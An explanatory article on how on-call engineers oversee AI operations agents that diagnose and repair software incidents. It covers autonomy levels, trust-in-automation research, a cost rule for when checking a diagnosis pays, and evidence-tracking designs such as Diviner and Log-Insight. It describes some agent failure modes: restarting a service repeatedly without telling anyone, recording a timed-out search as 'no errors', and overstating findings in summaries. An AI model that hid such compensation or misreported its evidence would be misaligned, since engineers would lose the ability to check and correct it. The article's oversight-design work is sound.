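# Human oversight of AI operations agents: how engineers check hypotheses, runbook steps and reasoning

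## What an operations agent does and what engineers have to judge

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates faults in running software. A large language model chooses a query, reads the result and uses it to choose the next one, until it finds a likely cause or gives up. Some agents only diagnose faults, others also propose a repair, and a few can carry one out. Vendors often sell them as an "AI SRE", after site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services working. The engineers on call do most of the oversight. They have to decide, often within minutes, whether to believe a diagnosis and whether to allow a change.

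### On-call work

Online services run day and night, so engineers take turns being on call. The on-call engineer answers alerts during a shift and restores service when something breaks. Google's *Being On-Call* describes the job as managing outages and making or vetting changes to production, the live system that customers use. Each team agrees how quickly its engineers must respond. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) gives five minutes as the typical limit for acknowledging an alert on Google's core infrastructure.

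An alert is an automatic message sent when a measurement crosses a limit. The limit usually reflects a service-level objective, an operating target such as "99% of checkouts finish within two seconds". An incident is a period in which the service misses its target or is about to. To find out what is wrong, the engineer reads telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use. Logs are records of single events, and a trace follows one request through every service that handles it. Many teams also keep runbooks, written procedures that list what to check and do for failures they have seen before.

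Engineers distinguish mitigation, which restores service, from root cause analysis, which explains the failure. During a major outage, mitigation comes first. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers to ignore the instinct to look for the cause while users are suffering, and compares them to pilots, who learn to keep the airplane flying before they troubleshoot. Engineers should still save logs and other evidence for the later analysis.

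Any failure follows from a long chain of earlier events, so "root cause" needs a definition. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. This may not be the first event or the component whose graphs look worst. An incident can also have several root causes that do harm only in combination.

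### A payment release that fills its memory

An example from the same survey shows how far an alert can be from its cause. An online shop's checkout service calls a payment service. A new release of the payment service keeps objects in a cache, a store of data held in memory for quick reuse, without limiting its size. As memory fills up, the program reclaims it through garbage collection, which takes processor time away from payments. Slow payments stay open longer, occupy more memory and trigger more collection. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* calls this loop the "GC death spiral".

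Checkout then makes things worse by resending payment calls that take too long, which adds load to a service that is already slow. Google gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the caller retries those a second later on top of the regular traffic, so the server then rejects 200, then 300. The initial excess of 1% keeps growing even though customer traffic hasn't increased. In the shop, checkout eventually becomes so slow that it misses its objective, and the alert fires on checkout even though nobody has changed anything there.

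The alert is a symptom, the abandoned orders are the impact, and the release configuration is the cause. Restarting the payment service empties its memory, so payments speed up and the alert may clear. But the same release is still running, and its cache immediately starts to fill again. A rollback restores the previous version, which removes the unbounded cache. Even then, the incident is over only when checkout meets its objective again and the queues of waiting requests have drained, because retries alone can keep a server overloaded after ordinary traffic has fallen to a level it used to handle.

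A restart can still be useful, because it can give an engineer time to prepare the rollback. It becomes a problem when somebody assumes the fault is gone because the alert has stopped.

### One investigation, step by step

An operations agent chooses its next step based on what it has found so far, whereas older monitoring tools run the same analysis on every incident. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it does at least two of these four things: has an explicit operational goal, keeps a lasting record of its investigation or hypotheses, repeatedly chooses what to observe next, and uses new evidence to decide whether to stop, escalate or act.

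Suppose such an agent covers the shop. The checkout alert starts it automatically, and it first checks whether the problem is new. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the company's own agent compares each incoming incident with investigations already active, typically over the previous 20 minutes, and either links it to one of them or opens a new investigation. A payment alert that arrives a few minutes after the checkout alert should therefore join the same investigation. If the agent links two unrelated incidents, an engineer can separate them.

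Next the agent checks which services checkout depends on, who owns them, what changed recently, and whether a runbook or an earlier incident fits. Recent changes deserve particular attention because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. Here the agent finds the new payment release and sees that checkout waits on payments.

The agent then forms competing hypotheses. AWS describes an agent that generates several at once and looks for evidence for and against each. Queries are useful when the hypotheses predict different results. In the shop, the agent's first query is a poor one because its result, that requests to the payment service are far above normal, fits both a rush of customers and a storm of retries. Its second query separates first attempts from repeats and rules out the rush of customers. The finished investigation might look like this.

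| Hypothesis | What should be true if it is right | What the telemetry shows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rush of customers | First attempts to pay rise before payments slow down | First attempts are flat; repeats account for the increase | Refuted |
| A fault in checkout | Requests lose time inside checkout's own code | Requests spend almost all their time waiting for payments | Refuted |
| A slow payment database | Database queries take longer than usual | Query times are normal | Refuted |
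| The payment release | Memory climbs on servers with the new version and stays level on the others | It does, and garbage collection pauses grow with it | Supported |

Telemetry is rarely this complete or consistent. Systems record only a sample of traces, clocks are out of sync and logs go missing. The agent cannot recover unrecorded data by reasoning, so when the remaining hypotheses fit the data equally well, it should take another measurement or report that it cannot tell them apart.

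The agent ends by reporting its conclusion and proposing a fix. In an example from AWS, the agent took four minutes to trace an alarm about server errors to a database that was rejecting writes after a recent code deployment. It posted the responsible code change to the team's chat and suggested either buying more database capacity or rolling the deployment back. As in the shop example, the choice is between relieving the pressure and removing its source.

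Zhao and colleagues write one turn of this loop as a formula:

*d* ~ π(*B*, *O*, *G*, *K*, *T*, *P*)

The decision *d* may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. The agent's policy π selects *d* based on the current candidate causes *B*, the observations so far *O*, the map of dependencies between services *G*, stored knowledge such as runbooks *K*, the available tools *T*, and the permissions *P*. If *d* is an action, it must belong to the set of actions that the agent may take without a new human decision. Further observations refine *B* but do not change that set. The agent therefore needs the same approval for a rollback whether it is nearly certain that the payment release is the cause or is guessing.

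### The conclusion, the path and the action

The engineer who receives the report has to judge three things. The first is the conclusion, here that the payment release caused the problem. The second is the path, meaning the queries and runbook steps that led to that conclusion. The third is the proposed action, which would change a live system and may be unsafe even if the diagnosis is correct.

A worked example in Microsoft's *Root Cause Analysis*, a page about the company's Azure SRE Agent, shows why engineers need to read an agent's conclusions carefully. Users get server errors when they open their orders. The agent rules out a bad deployment because the last one was three days ago and the errors began only 30 minutes ago. It then finds the database at 98% of its capacity, with one query taking 8.2 seconds, and concludes that the root cause is a missing index on the orders table, which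 makes each search read all 2.1 million rows. The evidence that the database is overloaded is strong, but the evidence that the missing index caused the incident is weaker. If nobody has changed the table's indexes since that deployment, the index was also missing yesterday, when the page worked, so something else must have changed, perhaps the traffic or the size of the table. Adding the index may well be the right repair, but the engineer would still not know what triggered the incident.

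The path in that example has a weakness. A three-day gap between deployment and errors is reasonable evidence against a bug that strikes immediately, but poor evidence against a slow leak. In the shop's case, the same rule could eliminate the true cause, because the payment release does no visible harm until its cache has filled. An engineer can catch this mistake only if the agent shows its query and its reason for ruling out the deployment, not just the verdict. Other errors on the path, such as querying the wrong service version or the wrong hour, are more mundane and probably easier to miss. Even when the conclusion is right, a faulty path gives engineers little reason to trust the agent next time.

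Whether an action is safe depends on the state of the system at that moment. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that a rollback is usually safe but may not be while the service is receiving a configuration change. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe another problem, which grows as AI writes more code. If dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version may also remove security patches and bug fixes. For the shop, the engineer would want to know what else shipped with the payment release.

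An action can also be acceptable before anyone knows the cause. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage in which the agent recommends a restart, and the engineer reads the plan and approves it. The restart fails. The agent then finds that neighbouring jobs in the same cluster are healthy, which suggests that the infrastructure is not at fault, and in under two minutes it traces the fault to a recent configuration change. Approving the restart was defensible as a quick attempt to restore service, but it did not establish the cause.

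A successful action can mislead engineers more than a failed one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google's internal agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after a mitigation and finishes if the alert has cleared. In the shop, a restart could pass that check whenever the cache takes longer to refill than the agent waits, so someone still has to look at the memory graph an hour later.

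### Authority levels

How much the engineer must judge depends on what the agent may do alone. Zhao and colleagues define five levels by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision.

| Level | What the system may do | What the human does | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interprets the result and acts | Valid data, calibrated scores |
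| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Selects the evidence and carries out every action | Citations, sources and stated uncertainty |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries, repeatedly | Approves conclusions and all changes | Restricted read tools, budgets, an audit log and a rule for stopping |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a bounded action, or execute it after explicit approval | Authorises the change | Checks beforehand, a preview, approval and a way to roll back |
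| L4, bounded closed loop | Investigate and execute reversible actions that people approved in advance | Sets the policy and reviews exceptions | Limits on actions, trials on a small scale, checks afterwards and a kill switch |

In the payment incident, an L0 tool would rank the payment service as the top suspect. An L1 copilot would summarise the graphs the engineer chose to give it. An L2 agent would carry out the investigation described above and leave the rollback to the engineer. An L3 agent would also prepare the rollback and run it once the engineer agreed. An L4 agent could roll back by itself if the team had approved that action for that service in advance, and the engineer might learn of it afterwards.

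An agent's level of autonomy describes its permissions and behaviour, so a better model or a more fluent explanation does not raise it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines each level by which tools can read, which tools can write, and which gates the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. It also separates drafting a change from applying it, which is roughly the difference between advice and operation.

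Google numbers its levels differently from the survey by Zhao and colleagues, so the two scales are easy to confuse. An agent that investigates alone while people make every change is L2 on the survey's scale and L1 on Google's, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe. An agent that acts after approval is L3 on the survey's scale and L2 on Google's, and one that acts alone in well-defined cases is L4 on the survey's scale and L3 on Google's. Google reserves L4 for systems that handle unfamiliar incidents from start to finish and change strategy when a first attempt fails.

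### Products in late 2026

Most research systems are at the lower levels: 20 of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited only advise or investigate. Commercial products have moved towards supervised action. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, previewed its DevOps Agent at the end of 2025 and, as InfoQ (2026) reported, later made it generally available. The product, now called AWS Ops Agent, proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and AWS states that nothing runs until the customer approves. That corresponds to L3, but customers have to switch on actions that create or modify resources, which are off by default according to AWS's *What's new*.

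Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, which has several run modes, and reports using more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services. PagerDuty, whose software alerts on-call engineers, has an agent that diagnoses incidents and recommends fixes (*SRE Agent in MS Teams now available for Early Access*, 2026). Google's internal system, AI Operator, acts alone on minor incidents but needs an engineer to approve critical operations.

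Microsoft (2026) suggests that teams new to such an agent start with one service and a familiar incident, because the engineers already know what a good answer looks like. During a real outage they usually do not know this, and checking the agent's work takes time they also need to restore service.

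## Theories of trust in automation and when checking is worth the time

Engineers and psychologists studied trust in automation in chemical plants and cockpits decades before language models existed. Their field, human factors, supplies much of the vocabulary for overseeing operations agents. Some of its findings apply almost unchanged to on-call work, but not all. They also don't settle whether five minutes of checking is worth the time during an outage.

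### Taking over from the machine

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to include emergencies. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching a controller run the plant may no longer be experienced at running it. That operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

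Diagnosis suffers along with manual control. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer paged at night about a slow checkout doesn't get that time. The agent has already run a dozen queries that the engineer hasn't seen, and if it also handled the last twenty payment incidents, the engineer may not remember which graph separates first attempts from retries.

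Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person monitoring it has an impossible task. That person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Where the details matter, she wrote, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace the disagreement back to the step where it starts. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made their own decisions and checking the computer added to their workload.

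She proposed that operators regularly take manual control or practice on a simulator. The equivalent for on-call engineers would be to investigate some incidents without the agent or replay old ones. Teams whose agent rarely fails may need this most, since their engineers get the least practice.

### Trust that matches reliability

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways in which people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without considering the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. An example of abuse would be a company that buys an agent, halves the on-call rota and leaves the remaining engineers to handle whatever the agent can't solve.

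False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose 1 release in 100 is faulty, and an agent flags 95% of the faulty releases and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 releases, it flags 95 faulty ones and 495 good ones, so about five warnings in six are wrong. An engineer who has been woken by several false alarms will probably read the next warning less carefully, even though the agent catches 95% of faulty releases.

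Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it, whereas reliance is a behaviour. An engineer may doubt a diagnosis and still approve the rollback because customers can't pay, so approvals alone are a poor measure of trust.

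The aim is for trust to match capability, which Lee and See call calibration. They also call for resolution, which means that trust changes about as much as capability does, and specificity, which means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time instead of to the system as a whole. An engineer who trusts an agent "about 85%" on every incident may be right on average but still trust it too much or too little on most incidents.

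Evidence for trust can come from performance, process or purpose. In the payment incident, performance would be the agent's record on earlier bad releases. Process would be how it works, including whether it compared servers running the old and new versions. Purpose would be what its makers built it to handle, perhaps faulty deployments but not network faults. Lee and See conclude from earlier research that trust based on only one of these is fragile. An engineer who knows only the agent's success rate cannot tell whether tonight's incident resembles those used to calculate it.

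Putting natural sceptics on call may not be safer. In one condition of an experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

### Automation as a team player

Calibrated trust requires information, much of which has to come from the agent while it works. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need to coordinate with each other. They must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, accept redirection, and maintain their common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions). Agreeing to work together includes a duty to tell the others before dropping out.

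An operations agent should show what it is investigating and what it plans to do next. The engineer should be able to redirect it ("leave the database, look at the release") without restarting the investigation. An agent that has run out of useful queries should report that instead of producing a weak conclusion.

Posting a finding doesn't ensure that teammates notice it. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed, so he phoned to make sure. If an agent posts "payment release suspected" as the fortieth message in an incident channel, someone will likewise have to check that colleagues saw it. But if the agent interrupts for every query, the important message gets lost among the others. Klein and colleagues say fixed thresholds for interrupting don't solve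 this, because in practice automation crosses them too early or too late.

Their most useful warning for operations is about automation that compensates for a problem without alerting anyone. When ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. As it nears the limit of its authority, the crew may have to take over late and unprepared. Bainbridge described the same effect in process plants, where a controller can hide a failure until it is beyond control. In the shop, an agent allowed to restart the payment service whenever memory runs high could keep checkout within its objective for days. The engineers might learn of the memory leak only when heavy traffic filled the cache faster than the restarts could clear it. Such an agent should report that it has restarted the same service six times since Monday, even though each restart worked.

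### Where the comparison with older automation fails

An autopilot has a limited set of modes, and pilots can learn where each is weak. An operations agent's weaknesses are harder to learn because they depend on the type of incident. It may diagnose releases that break immediately very well and slow leaks badly, yet sound equally confident about both. This makes specific trust circular, because the engineer needs to know the type of incident to decide how far to trust the agent, but the agent is supposed to identify that type. Engineers have to rely on features they can see before the diagnosis, such as the time since the last release or whether a runbook matches.

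Agents also differ from warning lights in that they explain their conclusions. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a mistaken agent gives a plausible causal explanation, with graphs, which can make its failure less obvious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

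The on-call engineer has one advantage over Bainbridge's operator, who couldn't keep up with a computer that weighed more factors and worked faster. The engineer can test a prediction that follows from the diagnosis without repeating the whole investigation. It might take an hour to think of the payment release as a possible cause, but comparing memory use on the old and new versions takes a few minutes.

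### A rule for when to check

Whether those minutes are well spent depends on a few quantities. The following rule is an illustration that comes from none of the papers above, and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that the diagnosis is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one, *V* the cost of checking, and *d* the chance that the check catches an error if there is one. Checking pays when

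(1 − *p*)*dC* > *V*

The left side is the average time a check saves. It is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, times the chance of noticing the error, times the loss avoided.

In the payment incident, suppose a wrong diagnosis wastes 40 minutes because the team rolls back the release, waits for the queues to drain, sees no improvement and starts again. Comparing memory on the two versions takes 5 minutes and exposes a wrong diagnosis 70% of the time. Then *dC* is 28 minutes, and checking is worth the time as long as *p* is below 1 − 5/28, or about 0.82. An engineer who puts the agent's chance of being right at 0.7 should check, because the 5-minute check saves 8.4 minutes on average. At 0.9 it saves only 2.8 minutes, so the engineer does better to approve the rollback and watch the result.

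| Situation | Check if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.82 |
| The agent links the right graph, so checking takes 1 minute | 0.96 |
| The check still takes 5 minutes but catches every error | 0.88 |
| The wrong action would cost 4 hours | 0.97 |
| The action is a restart that would waste only 5 minutes | Never |

Making the check faster moves the threshold further than making it perfect. A designer with limited time should therefore probably put the decisive query one click away before making the review more thorough. The last row understates the harm of a restart. Zhao and colleagues point out that actions change the evidence available to later decisions, and a restart erases the memory contents that could have identified the leak.

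The value of *p* has to come from either the agent's record on similar incidents or a confidence score that has proved accurate on past ones. An overall average can mislead. If the agent is right about 95% of sudden failures and 60% of slow leaks, and 70 of every 100 incidents are sudden, its average is 84.5%. That is above the threshold, so a team that looked only at the average would never check, and would lose 620 minutes to wrong diagnoses over 100 incidents. The total would be 686 minutes if the team checked every diagnosis and 434 if it checked only the 30 slow leaks. This example expresses Lee and See's specificity in minutes, and it assumes that the engineer can recognise a probable slow leak in advance.

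### Costs the rule omits

A check can also go wrong by rejecting a correct diagnosis. If it does so one time in ten, and each mistake delays the repair by 20 minutes, the threshold in the basic case falls from 0.82 to about 0.77. Peh and colleagues treat checking as a signal detection problem, in which a person must tell errors from correct output using imperfect evidence. Their formula gives how strong the contrary evidence must be before the person should reject the output. It multiplies the odds that the output is right by the ratio of the stakes when it is right to the stakes when it is wrong.

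Suppose rejecting a right diagnosis loses 20 minutes, accepting a wrong one loses 40, and correct decisions have no extra value. At *p* = 0.7, the engineer should reject the diagnosis if the new evidence is at least 1.2 times as likely to appear when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right. At *p* = 0.95, the ratio has to be at least 9.5. One odd-looking graph may therefore be enough to overrule a mediocre agent, but overruling a very good one should require much stronger evidence.

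The estimate of *d* is also too high if the engineer tends to make the same errors as the agent. An engineer who also assumes that a three-day-old release can't be the cause will review the evidence and agree with the agent. Asking a second agent built on the same model may add little for the same reason. If *d* drops to 0.2, checking is worth the time only when *p* is below 0.38, that is, when the agent is more likely to be wrong than right. Checking different data or starting from a rival hypothesis is more useful than carefully rereading the agent's report.

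The rule also assumes that a team can measure every loss in minutes and make it up over many incidents, but time saved on other incidents doesn't bring back deleted customer records. For actions that nobody can undo, a team is better off always requiring approval, even when *p* is high.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether engineers rely on an agent appropriately, researchers have to count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right advice), because overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose an agent is right in 80 of 100 incidents. One engineer accepts every diagnosis and is also right 80 times. Another overrides 10 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and finds the true cause each time, but also rejects 10 of the 80 right ones, and so is right 80 times too. The first engineer has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of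 zero, while the second has rates of 50% and 12.5%. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, warn that scoring people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion.

These counts can't show whether the advice changed anything, because an engineer who agrees with the agent may already have had the right answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten use a newer pair of measures that address this problem. Participants decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. An engineer who scores 0.8 on the first measure and 0.4 on the second takes good advice but gives up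 correct answers too easily.

Both measures need a first opinion from the engineer, which is easy to collect in a replay of old incidents but hard to collect during an outage. The existing studies also differ from on-call work. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 used novices, and that most research on these measures involves tasks with a known answer, where people either accept or reject the AI's advice. An agent's diagnosis is often partly right. If it names the correct service but the wrong trigger, an engineer who accepts the rollback and keeps looking for the trigger has relied on it sensibly, but a count of acceptances and rejections can't record that decision.

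## How published designs show hypotheses and the evidence for them

An engineer can accept part of a diagnosis only if the agent's report separates what the agent measured, what it inferred and what it guessed. Fluent prose makes these hard to tell apart. Several companies and researchers have published designs that store them separately, and their descriptions show what an engineer can open and check during an incident.

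### Evidence records and tool outcomes

The most detailed design is Meta's. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents in the company's recommendation and ranking systems. The agent only advises, and engineers decide on every mitigation.

Diviner keeps an explicit list of hypotheses instead of relying on the chat history as its memory. It marks each one as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the observations behind that status. The "unresolved" label is useful to a reviewer. If three of five hypotheses are still unresolved, the leading one may be ahead only because the agent tested it first.

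The software stores observations in evidence records, separate from the text that the language model writes. A record holds the observation or a link to it, the query's target and time range, the service that supplied the data, the plan step that required the query, and the outcome. A finding adds an interpretation and a confidence level, and must cite at least one record. Generated text never enters the evidence store, so the model can't cite its own earlier statements as evidence. An engineer can treat any claim that has no supporting record as a guess.

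Diviner sorts the outcomes of tool calls into four classes.

| Outcome | What it can prove | Example from the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Data returned | It may support or refute a hypothesis, once its source and scope check out | Memory use on each payment server |
| Valid but empty | It may count against a hypothesis, but only for the target and period of the query | No configuration changes since Monday |
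| Invalid or denied | Nothing; the agent must correct the request or report the missing permission | The agent may not read a server's memory contents |
| Timeout, throttling or service failure | Nothing; the failure stays in the trace | A search of the database log runs out of time |

The failure classes prevent a failed search from being recorded as evidence that there were no errors. A search for database errors that times out returns no errors, and a summary can easily turn that into "no database errors found". In Diviner, ordinary code decides which results count as evidence, so the model can't make this mistake in the record. According to AWS, its own agent had a similar problem in practice. Investigations on very large logs could fail silently when a query timed out, until a change in June 2026 sent such queries to a different tool.

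Diviner similarly restricts its use of past incidents. It searches them for likely causes and useful tests, but only evidence from the current incident can support a finding. In Microsoft's missing-index example, the agent adds that a similar fix was recorded in an incident three weeks earlier. Under Diviner's rule, that record would be a good reason to examine the table's indexes, but it would not count as evidence of what is wrong today.

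### From alert to conclusion in Diviner

In Diviner, a language model called the "Lead" plans the investigation, and several workers each answer one question. Ordinary code, called the runtime, controls what they may do. Diviner's algorithm runs as follows when applied to the payment incident.

1. The runtime looks for a workflow that fits the alert. Service owners write these workflows, which resemble runbooks with branches. The Lead turns the workflow into a plan whose steps each state a question, a target, a time window and an expected observation.
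2. The Lead proposes checks, such as comparing memory use on the old and new payment versions.
3. The runtime confirms that the agent has the permissions and budget for these checks, then runs independent ones in parallel. Each worker sees only its own question, the relevant context and the tools it needs.
4. The runtime admits valid observations as evidence and saves the state of the investigation.
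5. The Lead updates the status of each hypothesis and changes the plan. It may add a branch, drop one that the evidence contradicts, or move a check forward. The cycle then starts again at step 2.
6. When the Lead proposes a conclusion, a separate Review Agent compares it with the recorded evidence. If the evidence supports the conclusion, Diviner sends it to the engineer. Otherwise the gaps go back into the plan as questions.
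7. If the deadline arrives first, Diviner returns a partial assessment that lists what remains unknown.

Writing down the expected observation in step 1 helps the engineer see when a prediction fails, such as when the plan predicted that memory would climb only on the new version and it climbed on both. Without the written prediction, an agent could describe almost any rise in memory as confirmation.

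The Review Agent in step 6 checks the Lead's claims against the evidence before the engineer does. Suppose the Lead concludes that the payment release caused the incident through a cache with no size limit. The records show memory climbing on the new version, but not what is filling it. The Review Agent should keep the claim about the release and return the claim about the cache as a question, such as "What occupies the memory on the new version?" The design limits the number of review rounds so that disagreement between the two models can't last the whole outage. Ghosh and colleagues tested Diviner's design only as a whole, so their results don't show how many errors this review catches.

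Partial assessments matter because Diviner identifies the exact root cause in only 45% of the investigations that Meta scored. In the shop, an incomplete assessment that points to the new release, rules out the database and recommends a memory profile would still give the engineer enough to consider a rollback. A system that had to name a cause by the deadline might have presented the cache as a finding.

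### A complete record for the payment incident

The tables below show Diviner's fields with invented values. In this example, a new release went to half of the payment servers on Monday at 10:00, and the checkout alert fired on Thursday at 02:10. The first table holds four evidence records.

| Field | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did database queries slow down? | Did database queries slow down? | Does memory use differ between versions? | Did anyone change the servers' configuration? |
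| Service queried | Database log | Metrics store | Metrics store | Configuration history |
| Target | Payment database, primary copy | Payment database, primary copy | All payment servers, by version | All payment servers |
| Time range | Thu 01:00–02:15 | Thu 01:00–02:15 | Mon 10:00–Thu 02:15 | Mon 10:00–Thu 02:15 |
| Worker and instructions | Worker 1, database latency v7 | Worker 1, database latency v7 | Worker 2, memory comparison v3 | Worker 3, recent changes v12 |
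| Outcome | Timeout | Data returned | Data returned | Valid but empty |
| Observation | None | Median query time stays at 4 ms | New version climbs from 3.0 to 7.6 GB; old version stays at 3.0 GB | No changes |

The second table holds the hypotheses that cite them.

| Field | The payment release leaks memory | The payment database is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Supported | Refuted |
| Evidence for | E3; E4 removes one alternative explanation | None |
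| Evidence against | None | E2 |
| Attempted, but not evidence | None | E1 |
| Still open | What fills the memory | Nothing |
| Next test | Profile the memory of one server on the new version | None |

If the agent had stopped after E1, the database hypothesis would have to stay unresolved. An engineer who saw "refuted" next to a timeout would immediately know that something had gone wrong.

An engineer can also check whether a graph's time range is too short without rerunning anything. Memory on the new version, for example, rises by 4.6 GB in about 64 hours, or roughly 0.07 GB an hour. Over the 75-minute window that the agent used for the database, the line would have looked almost level. The engineer would still see the gap between the two versions, but not the steady climb that points to a leak.

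### Percentages that an engineer can query again

Diviner's records let an engineer retrace a search. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system at Huawei that reduces much of the evidence to a few numbers that an engineer can recompute. The work began with logs too large for the company's language model, which accepts 46,000 characters per request. Half an hour of logs during an incident can exceed two million lines and 1.2 billion characters.

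Ordinary code therefore does most of the analysis, in a pipeline of six stages. Log-Insight first takes a random sample of 10,000 lines to determine the format, then a second sample that favours errors and covers rare kinds of message. It identifies what each column means using rules from the engineers who run the service, such as which return code stands for a database timeout. It then groups messages that differ only in details like a number or an address.

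The fourth stage discards detail that takes up space without helping the diagnosis. Log-Insight measures the variety in each column with Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log₂ *P*(*v*), where *P*(*v*) is the share of lines with the value *v*. In an example with 1,000 lines, the timestamps have an entropy of 9.96 bits, close to the maximum, because almost every line has a different timestamp. The return codes have 1.56 bits, about as much variety as three equally common values. Log-Insight keeps the return codes and replaces the timestamps with one sample and a measure of how unique they are. The cut-off is based on a count of the different values in a column. The column keeps its values if that count is at most 50 or less than 5% of the number of lines.

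The fifth stage compares errors with successes. It raises a "Critical Hint" for a value *v* if

*P*(*v* | error) > 0.01 and *P*(*v* | error) / (*P*(*v* | success) + ε) > 3

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In words, the value must appear in more than 1% of error logs and be over three times as common there as in success logs. Only then does a language model receive the hints and the most important message groups, and write a ranked list of possible causes.

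Every report has a Forensic Evidence section that contains the fifth stage's output unchanged. One entry shows a server address that appears in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues say an engineer can check such a figure in the log database in under 30 seconds.

A check that quick can be worthwhile even if it rarely finds a mistake. Suppose, as before, that a wrong diagnosis wastes 40 minutes, and that the re-query exposes it only 10% of the time. Checking then saves time on average whenever the agent is right in less than 87.5% of similar incidents. The low detection rate is realistic because the query confirms that a percentage is correct, but not that it is related to the cause.

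Engineers can also use the raw numbers to spot exaggerated wording. In the same example, the model's summary describes one client version as "responsible for 26.5% of errors", but the evidence is that this version appears in 26.5% of error logs and in none of the success logs. That is a strong association, but the other 73.5% of error logs don't contain the version, and an engineer should ask what those have in common. The entry gives percentages without counts, so an engineer can also use the re-query to check whether "0% of success logs" means none of 10,000 or none of six.

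The threshold creates a less obvious gap. A value that appears in more than a third of success logs can never be over three times as common among errors, because a share can't exceed 100%. In the shop, half of the servers run the new payment release, so it would appear in roughly half of the successful requests. Even if every error came from that release, the ratio would be about 2, and Log-Insight would give no hint. The model might still find the release by reading the message groups, but an engineer can't conclude from a missing hint that the two versions behave alike. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues add that incidents with slow responses and few errors may need different statistics. The shop's first hours would also fit that description.

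### How well Log-Insight ranks causes

Huawei tested the system on 11 past incidents for which the responsible engineers had recorded the true cause. The logs ranged from 162 to 3.54 million lines. Because the sampling and the language model involve chance, the researchers ran the system ten times on each incident, for 110 runs. They used a second language model to find the rank of the true cause in each list. A human expert independently scored 20% of the results and gave the same rank more than 90% of the time.

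The main measure is mean reciprocal rank. Each run scores 1 if the correct cause is ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and 0 if it is missing, and the scores are averaged. Log-Insight scored 0.790. It ranked the correct cause in the top three in over 90% of runs and omitted it in 4 runs. Runs took 27 seconds on average.

The researchers also compared Log-Insight with simpler methods on three of the incidents. The model scored 0.45 with a random selection of raw logs, 0.56 with grouped messages but no statistics, and 0.84 with the full system. The difference depended heavily on log volume. With 1,325 lines the scores were 0.80, 0.80 and 0.88, in the same order, but with 3.54 million lines they were 0.25, 0.40 and 0.95. A team with small logs may therefore gain little accuracy from the statistics, although its engineers would still get figures they can check.

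Eleven incidents from one company are a small sample. The ten repetitions measure only how stable the system is on those incidents, so they don't indicate how it would do on others. The measure also doesn't cover whether the evidence shown with a correct cause supports that cause.

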